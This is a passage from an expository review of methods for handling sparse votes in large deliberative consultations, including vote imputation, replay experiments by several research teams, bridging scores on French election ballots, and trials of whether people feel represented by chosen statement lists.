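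The standard error is about 1.9 points, compared with 2.7 for the 200 real votes alone, so adding the predictions reduces the error about as much as another 200 real votes would. This improvement depends on the individual predictions being accurate. With the less accurate model, whose errors cancelled out, the standard error would be 2.8 points, and the organisers would do slightly better using only the real votes.

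Correcting all 275 statements in a pool like the 2023 one, at 200 votes each, would take 55,000 votes, or about 1,600 people casting 34 votes each. Correcting only the 40 statements nearest the cut-off would take 8,000 votes, or about 235 people. The sample has to be random, and the people in it have to answer. If the organisers also need a figure for a 10% minority, they should sample extra members of that group, because 200 people will include only about 20 of them.

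The last option is to reduce the number of missing votes that need filling in. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, note that organisers of large conversations may need to remove statements that are too similar, partly to keep votes from becoming too sparse. Organisers can also use predictions only to draw up a shortlist for a real vote, as the Remesh projects did. Adding a few randomly chosen statements that missed the shortlist to the final ballot would take little extra work and would show how often the model excludes something people want.

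### Whose vote is a filled cell?

Grossi's democratic objection, that imputation attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them, holds even if the model makes no mistakes. A vote is something a person does as well as information about them. If someone had asked Jonas about C on another day, he might have agreed with it, but he might also have wanted to read it twice, argue about it or refuse to answer. Predicting his vote takes those choices away, and he can't contest a vote if he doesn't know it was recorded for him.

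The objection is stronger when the prediction is wrong. The methods above predicted that Jonas would agree with the people around him, but he was the only one who disagreed. Counting such predictions as votes adds dissenters to the majority they oppose. People who cast few votes lose the most, because more of their entries in the matrix come from other people's votes.

The usual reply is that leaving cells empty also involves an assumption. Ranking by approval rate gives the same order as filling each statement's empty cells with its own average, so anyone who applies that ranking to the whole public assumes that people who did not answer would vote like those who did. In the two-group example, that assumption turned 50% support into 74%. Counting empty cells as disapproval, as Lindeboom and colleagues did for their worst case, assumes something even less likely. Producing a collective order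 from a sparse matrix always requires guessing about the people who did not answer.

This reply works well for totals but less well for individual cells. An opinion poll also estimates what millions of people think from a thousand answers, and few would say that it casts votes for the rest. An estimate that about 82% of participants would probably agree with X describes the group, and someone can test it, within its margin of error, with a fresh sample. But writing "agree" in Jonas's row makes a claim about him in particular. Weighting, the Community Notes intercept and the correction with real votes can all produce group figures without publishing such claims about individuals.

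Predicted votes may be difficult to avoid when choosing a representative set, because the choice depends on which people approve which combination of statements. A reasonable compromise would be to label every predicted vote, let participants see and overrule the predictions made for them, and check that the chosen set is still representative when only the real votes are counted.

It also matters whether people consent to having their votes filled in. Gudiño and colleagues imagine software agents that each citizen trains and controls, and that could vote for them. Someone who chose such an agent and could correct it would have less reason to complain than someone whose votes a platform filled in after they closed the page. The researchers do not think the language models they tested are ready for that role.

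## Replays of real votes and experiments with participants

Hidden-answer tests measure how well a method predicts votes, but they don't test the lists of statements that organisers publish. Researchers can test those lists with replays. In a replay, they treat the votes from a finished consultation or election as the complete truth, run a method on only some of them, and then use all of them to judge the result.

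Most consultations don't have complete votes, so a replay usually has to invent some. Three research teams handled this differently.

| | Source of votes | Missing votes | Popular statements | Result judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halpern and colleagues | 13 Polis conversations | filled in with a factor model | removed above 60% approval | sets of 5, 7 and 10 |
| Lindeboom and colleagues | 18 Polis conversations and 100 synthetic elections | counted as disapproval | removed above 50% approval | sets of 8 |
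| Blair and colleagues | two French elections | none, the ballots were complete | kept | full rankings |

### Representative sets from twenty answers per person

Halpern and colleagues tested their adaptive method, which uses earlier votes to choose which statements the next participant sees. Each simulated participant voted on 20 statements. The team tested three set sizes on each of the 13 conversations, for a total of 39 problems, and ran each problem ten times.

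The benchmark comes from the method's stopping rule. For a chosen set of k statements, find the outside statement that would raise the proportional approval score the most if added, and call that gain g. Then:

- benchmark score = 1 / (k × g)

A score above 1 guarantees that the set satisfies extended justified representation and the related condition on averages. A lower score gives a weaker guarantee. At 0.75, for example, the set is certain to protect only groups at least a third larger than usual.

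In the earlier example, 51% of participants approve only A statements and 49% approve only B statements. The benchmark rates sets of ten as follows.

| Chosen set | Gain from the best addition | Benchmark score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 A, 0 B | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 9 A, 1 B | 0.245 | 0.41 |
| 7 A, 3 B | 0.123 | 0.82 |
| 5 A, 5 B | 0.085 | 1.18 |

A set can miss the benchmark and still be representative. Suppose 12 of 100 people approve a statement X that is not among the ten chosen. Nine of them approve none of the chosen statements, and three approve one. Adding X would raise the score by (9 × 1 + 3 × 1/2)/100 = 0.105, so the benchmark score is 0.95. But a group needs ten members to have a claim to representation, and any ten of these twelve include someone who approves a chosen statement, so leaving out X does not violate extended justified representation. Halpern and colleagues use the benchmark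 anyway because checking that property directly is computationally hard.

| Method | Votes it could use | Benchmark result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most approved statements | all | below 1 in 38% of cases |
| Adaptive, reusing old votes | 20 per person | at least 1 in 83% of cases, and at least 0.75 in all |
| Adaptive, discarding old votes after each swap | 20 per person | often below 1 |
| Proportional search | all | often well above 1 |

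Approval voting passed in 62% of cases, which Halpern and colleagues call surprisingly good. It already had every vote, so collecting more would not have prevented its failures. Some of those failures may have been harmless, like the score of 0.95 above, but the paper reports that some scores were far below 1.

The adaptive method did well with between 87 and 1,000 participants, while the worst-case proofs for sets of this size require millions or billions. But many of the statement pools were small. In three of the twelve conversations whose sizes the paper lists, 20 answers covered at least half of the pool, and only two of the twelve had more statements than the 275 in the 2023 exercise on AI principles. The 83% figure combines all these cases, so it may be too optimistic for a large pool.

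For a second replay with a much larger pool, Halpern and colleagues combined votes from two politically distant Reddit forums, r/politics and r/Conservative. The data had 608 users and 2,135 comments, and each method chose ten of the comments.

| | Most approved comments | Proportional search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users who approve at least seven of the ten | about 60% | about 40% |
| Users who approve at most one | about 25% | under 10% |

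Both methods in this table had all the votes. Approval voting scored only 0.68 on the benchmark. The adaptive method scored close to 1 and spread approvals about as evenly as the proportional search, using only 20 votes per user, less than 1% of the matrix. However, the researchers built the division into the data by choosing those two forums, so the replay shows what can happen in a split public but doesn't measure how often it happens.

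### How filled-in votes shape the result

The "complete" votes in these replays were mostly predictions. Halpern and colleagues used matrix factorisation to fill the gaps in both the Polis and the Reddit data. They needed these predictions only for the experiment, since real participants would answer the method's queries in a live consultation.

The predicted votes probably made the adaptive method's task easier. Factor models tend to erase opinions that nobody else shares, so the simulated public is likely to fall into tidier blocs than the real one. With tidier blocs, a few answers reveal more about everyone else, and more large groups have several approved statements in common, which gives approval voting more chances to fail. Both the 38% and the 83% could therefore be too favourable to the adaptive method, but measuring by how much would require complete real votes.

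Converting predictions into votes can also distort the data. Suppose 60% of respondents agree with a statement, 40% disagree, and their other votes do not help predict who agrees. On a scale from −1 (disagree) to 1 (agree), a factor model would predict about 0.2 for everyone. If a replay counts every positive prediction as agreement, it will record almost everyone as agreeing.

### What removing popular statements leaves untested

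Halpern and colleagues removed statements that more than 60% of participants approved because most datasets contained several almost universally popular ones, which would have made the test trivial. They add that an organiser might do the same to learn what people think beyond the uncontroversial points.

For the 2023 AI principles, this filter would have removed the entire final result, since every principle in it needed at least 72.3% agreement in each opinion group. It would have removed at least half of the whole pool, because the median score was 0.70 and a principle with that score has at least 70% agreement in each group. The replays therefore provide little evidence about choosing among widely approved principles, which was the organisers' main task.

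A selection from such a pool can still leave some voters unrepresented. Suppose an organiser chooses ten principles that each have 85% approval.

- If the disapproval is scattered, so that everyone rejects one or two of the ten, adding another principle with 85% approval gains about 0.09. The benchmark score is about 1.1.
- If the same 15% of people reject all ten and agree on some other principle that nobody else likes, adding that principle gains 0.15. The benchmark score is 0.67.

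The approval rates are the same in both cases, but the second list leaves out a group large enough to deserve a principle. A 60% filter would remove all ten principles before the replay began, so the replay could not reveal this problem. For AI principles, it would be better to remove only statements with nearly universal approval, or none, and to report the results with and without this filter.

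### Covering people with eight statements

Lindeboom and colleagues judged each set of statements by its coverage, the share of participants who approve at least one statement in the set. Their 18 conversations were on subjects such as Austrian climate policy, housing and Brexit. Because 18 datasets were too few for firm conclusions, they also generated 100 artificial elections, each with 1,000 voters and 400 statements.

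With all votes available, both of the paper's methods covered more people than approval voting in every Polis dataset. On average, the better of the two covered 6.3% more people than approval voting and 8.6% more than a local search for proportional approval voting. The proportional method sometimes covered fewer people than approval voting because it is designed to give large groups more than one statement. In the synthetic elections, where nearly everyone could be covered, the differences were about 1%.

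They then limited the data available to the methods. Participants answered an average of one to five sets of 20 statements each, and in some runs each answer had a 10% chance of being wrong.

| What the method saw | Coverage compared with complete, correct votes |
| --- | --- |
| One set of 20 answers per person, all correct | 85–95% |
| All answers, 10% wrong | 95–97% |
| One set per person, 10% wrong | 70–80% |
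| Five sets per person, 10% wrong | 85–95% |

With complete votes, average coverage was about 80%, so one set of correct answers per person covered roughly 68% to 76% of participants. Approval voting with all the votes would cover about 75%. In this replay, the better rule roughly made up for the missing votes, but it did not clearly beat approval voting with full information the way it had in the test of proportional sets.

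The 10% error rate is harsh because approvals made up only 8.9% of the matrix. If one answer in ten flips, 8.0% of all cells hold real approvals and 9.1% hold false ones, so more than half of the approvals the method receives are mistakes. Careless clicking would do less damage in a pool where most votes are agreements.

Lindeboom and colleagues count every missing vote as disapproval to get the worst case for coverage. They caution that this may not be the worst case for the percentages in the table, which compare two versions of a method, because filling the gaps differently could lower one version's coverage more than the other's.

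With 20 answers per person, both teams' adaptive methods came close to their full-information results, even though one team filled in missing votes with a factor model and the other counted them as disapprovals. This makes it less likely that either way of handling missing votes produced the result by itself. But the simulated participants always answered every statement on their ballot, while many real Polis participants leave after a few votes. When the method is selecting ten statements, an adaptive ballot of 20 contains the ten currently selected and ten possible replacements. Someone who sees the current ten first and leaves after six answers provides no information about the replacements.

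### Removing votes from complete ballots

Blair and colleagues used real approval ballots that people had filled in for every candidate during the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007. The 2002 dataset has 2,597 voters and 16 candidates, and the 2007 dataset has 2,836 voters and 12 candidates.

They compared three bridging scores: pairwise disagreement, the p-mean and Polis's group-aware consensus. For the p-mean, they used the version that takes the lower of the two sides' approval rates for each division.

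Even with no votes missing, the scores ranked the candidates differently. In 2007, pairwise disagreement and the p-mean ranked the centrist François Bayrou first, with 47% approval, while group-aware consensus ranked him 11th of 12. The candidate it ranked first had lower approval than Bayrou and a less varied group of supporters. In 2002, the p-mean and group-aware consensus both ranked Jean-Pierre Chevènement (30% approval) first, ahead of Lionel Jospin (40%). An organiser who wants principles that most people accept would need to add a minimum approval rate to any of these scores.

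To test missing votes, Blair and colleagues kept between 5% and 95% of the votes and repeated each test 20 times. In one version they removed votes at random. In the other they simulated Polis's lottery. They compared each score's new ranking with its own ranking from the complete ballots, using Kendall's τ:

- τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means two rankings are in the same order, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. At 0.5, three in four pairs of items are in the same order in both rankings.

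The rankings from pairwise disagreement and the p-mean stayed highly correlated with their full-data versions when votes were removed at random, and they were stable under the simulated lottery. The ranking from group-aware consensus changed noticeably once fewer than half of the votes remained. Under the lottery, its correlation with the original ranking became negative in both elections when few votes remained, meaning the order was partly reversed. Blair and colleagues note that the median Polis dataset in PrefLib contains only 15.5% of the possible votes, well inside the range where the score became unreliable. They suspect that the cause is the grouping step, because it works poorly when votes are sparse and the rest of the calculation depends on it.

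The small number of candidates probably exaggerated this weakness. The replay followed Polis in grouping only participants with at least seven votes. When there are just 12 or 16 candidates, randomly removing votes soon leaves almost nobody with that many.

| Share of votes kept | 2002 voters with at least seven | 2007 voters with at least seven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | about 2,000 | about 1,100 |
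| 25% | about 210 | about 40 |
| 15% | about 15 | about 2 |

At 15%, group-aware consensus would use only a handful of voters, while the other scores used thousands. But in a pool of 200 statements, someone who answers 15% has cast 30 votes and easily qualifies for inclusion. The replay shows that the single grouping is fragile, but not how badly the score would do on a large pool that is equally sparse.

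Blair and colleagues ran a separate check that is more relevant to large pools. They recomputed the published scores for a Polis conversation with 371 statements. Using Polis's own groups, they reproduced the scores exactly. When they formed the groups themselves from the same votes, with a method as close to Polis's as they could make it, the correlation with the published scores fell to a τ of 0.773. About one pair of statements in nine changed order, and one statement's score moved by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1.

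They also repeated the removal test on three smaller sets of complete ballots with 60 to 82 voters each, two from a poster competition in San Sebastián and one from a Czech university choosing tutorials. On these sets, group-aware consensus came closer to the other two methods but still did worse overall.

All of these tests measure stability by comparing each score's ranking only with its own earlier ranking, so a rule that always listed candidates alphabetically would get a perfect τ. When Blair and colleagues varied the p-mean's parameter, every value was about equally stable, including p = 1, which is the approval rate when ballots are complete. Stability is therefore a reason to prefer these scores to Polis's single grouping, but not to prefer bridging to plain approval.

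They also applied the scores to a real sparse conversation, about a $15 minimum wage in Seattle, with 339 voters, 54 statements and 15.7% of the votes. The three scores chose three different winners:

| Score | Top statement | Approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise disagreement | income inequality needs action, and this is an imperfect start | 72% |
| p-mean | no business should pay less than a livable wage | 63% |
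| Group-aware consensus | customers will pay more and may go out less | 59% |

Without complete votes, it is impossible to check which ranking is closest to the truth, and Blair and colleagues present the case only as a description. But the choice of score matters, since one winner is a defense of the policy on principle and another is a warning about its costs.

### Partial rankings of things that have a true order

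In an experiment, researchers can recruit people to fill in exactly the ballots a method needs. Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, recruited 432 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants ordered countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. Each category had 36 items, but each question showed only five.

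These questions have correct answers, which most people may not know. The researchers therefore used the "surprisingly popular" method, in which each person gives their own answer and predicts what others will say. The method selects the answer that is more common than people predicted.

Suppose 65% of people say yes when asked whether São Paulo is the capital of Brazil, and expect 90% of others to agree. The other 35% know it is Brasília, but expect 75% to say yes because they know the mistake is common. The average prediction for "yes" is then 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 75% ≈ 85%. Only 65% actually say yes, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

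Hosseini and colleagues built two versions for partial rankings. One corrects the order within each set of five and then combines the sets with an ordinary voting rule. The other combines the votes first and then corrects the order of each pair. Both came significantly closer to the true order than the Copeland rule did on the votes alone.

Ballots that asked for more information produced better results. Of nine formats that combined different kinds of votes and predictions, two did best. In one, people ranked all five items and predicted the group's ranking. In the other, they named their top three in no order but still predicted the group's ranking. If that result carried over to other subjects, organisers could ask people to do less ranking.

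How the researchers chose the sets of five limits what we can conclude from the result about large pools. They spaced the items six places apart in the true order, so one set contained the items in places 1, 7, 13, 19 and 25, the next contained 2, 8, 14, 20 and 26, and so on. By this formula, the 36 items fall into six separate groups, and nobody compared items from different groups. For example, nobody compared the largest country with the second largest. In total, people compared only 84 of the 630 possible pairs.

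A full order was still possible because each chain ran evenly from the top of the true ranking to the bottom, so an item that won nearly all of its comparisons in one chain belonged near the winners of the others. Organisers of a vote on principles could not build such chains without knowing the order beforehand. The comparison between the surprisingly popular method and ordinary voting is still fair because both used the same sets, but the accuracy of either method might not hold for sets drawn at random.

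The deeper difficulty is that a public choice of principles has no correct answer to check against. Suppose 80% of people support principle P and they expected 85% support, while 60% support Q and they expected only 40%. Q is surprisingly popular, but only because people underestimated its support. Ranking Q above P for that reason would measure how well participants know one another instead of what they want. Using predictions would make more sense for factual questions, such as which of two instructions is more likely to stop a chatbot from inventing sources.

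### Asking people whether they feel represented

When there is no true ranking to check a result against, an experiment can ask people to judge the result. Gelauff describes a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat, with a nationally representative sample, that compared Polis's summary of a conversation with one produced by a social-choice algorithm and one based on abstract argumentation, a method that maps which arguments count against others. Gelauff reports that people felt better represented by the social-choice summary than by Polis's.

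The replays show that methods designed for representation can satisfy formal conditions that a list of popular statements fails. Venkat's result supports them by suggesting that people can notice this kind of difference. But the comparisons differ, because Halpern and colleagues and Lindeboom and colleagues compared their methods with approval voting, and neither team tested Polis's consensus score or its summary. Gelauff also doesn't report the size of the effect in the trial, so it could be large or barely noticeable.

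A trial of representation should report how many people feel left out and whether they share the same views, because an average score can hide this. Suppose people rate how well a list represents them, and 85% give it five out of five while the other 15% give it one. Its average is 4.4, so it beats a second list that everyone rates 4.2, even though the first list leaves 15% of people feeling badly represented.

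Human judgement is especially important for generative social choice. If the language model that drafts the statements is wrong about someone's views, it can give them an unsuitable statement and predict that they like it. To test the matching, participants should rate how well two statements express their view, one matched to them and one matched to someone else, without knowing which is which. The second statement provides a comparison, because people may give high ratings to any fluent, agreeable text. The difference between the two ratings would show whether the matching works.

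The same problem could affect a trial of AI principles. Almost anyone can feel represented by a promise that a chatbot will be honest and helpful. A list that also includes a rule on a contested question, such as whether the chatbot may give medical advice, could get lower ratings even though it is more informative about how the chatbot will behave.

### Testing the methods on AI principles

None of the replays used votes on AI principles, but the organisers of the 2023 exercise released their anonymised votes, so someone could run one. A researcher could set aside a random fifth of the votes, use the rest to choose lists of principles by consensus score, approval rate and a proportional method, and then estimate each list's support from the votes set aside. This would avoid treating filled-in votes as the truth. The researcher could also compare the lists, and if they share most of their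 principles, the choice of rule matters less than the replays on divisive statements suggest.

A researcher could not use hidden votes to determine whether a list is representative, because few people answered the same combination of statements. The researcher would need new participants to read each complete list, which would take only a few minutes per person with lists of ten principles. Participants could mark every principle they reject and name anything important that is missing. The researcher could then check directly whether some large group approves nothing on a list.

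An experiment could also test how people react to an adaptive ballot, which every replay only simulates. A new group would be split at random, with one half seeing randomly picked statements and the other half seeing statements chosen by an adaptive method. If the adaptive half got more divisive statements and left sooner, some of the savings found in the replays would disappear. The people who left might also hold different views from those who stayed, so the method would choose its next statements based on a biased set of answers.
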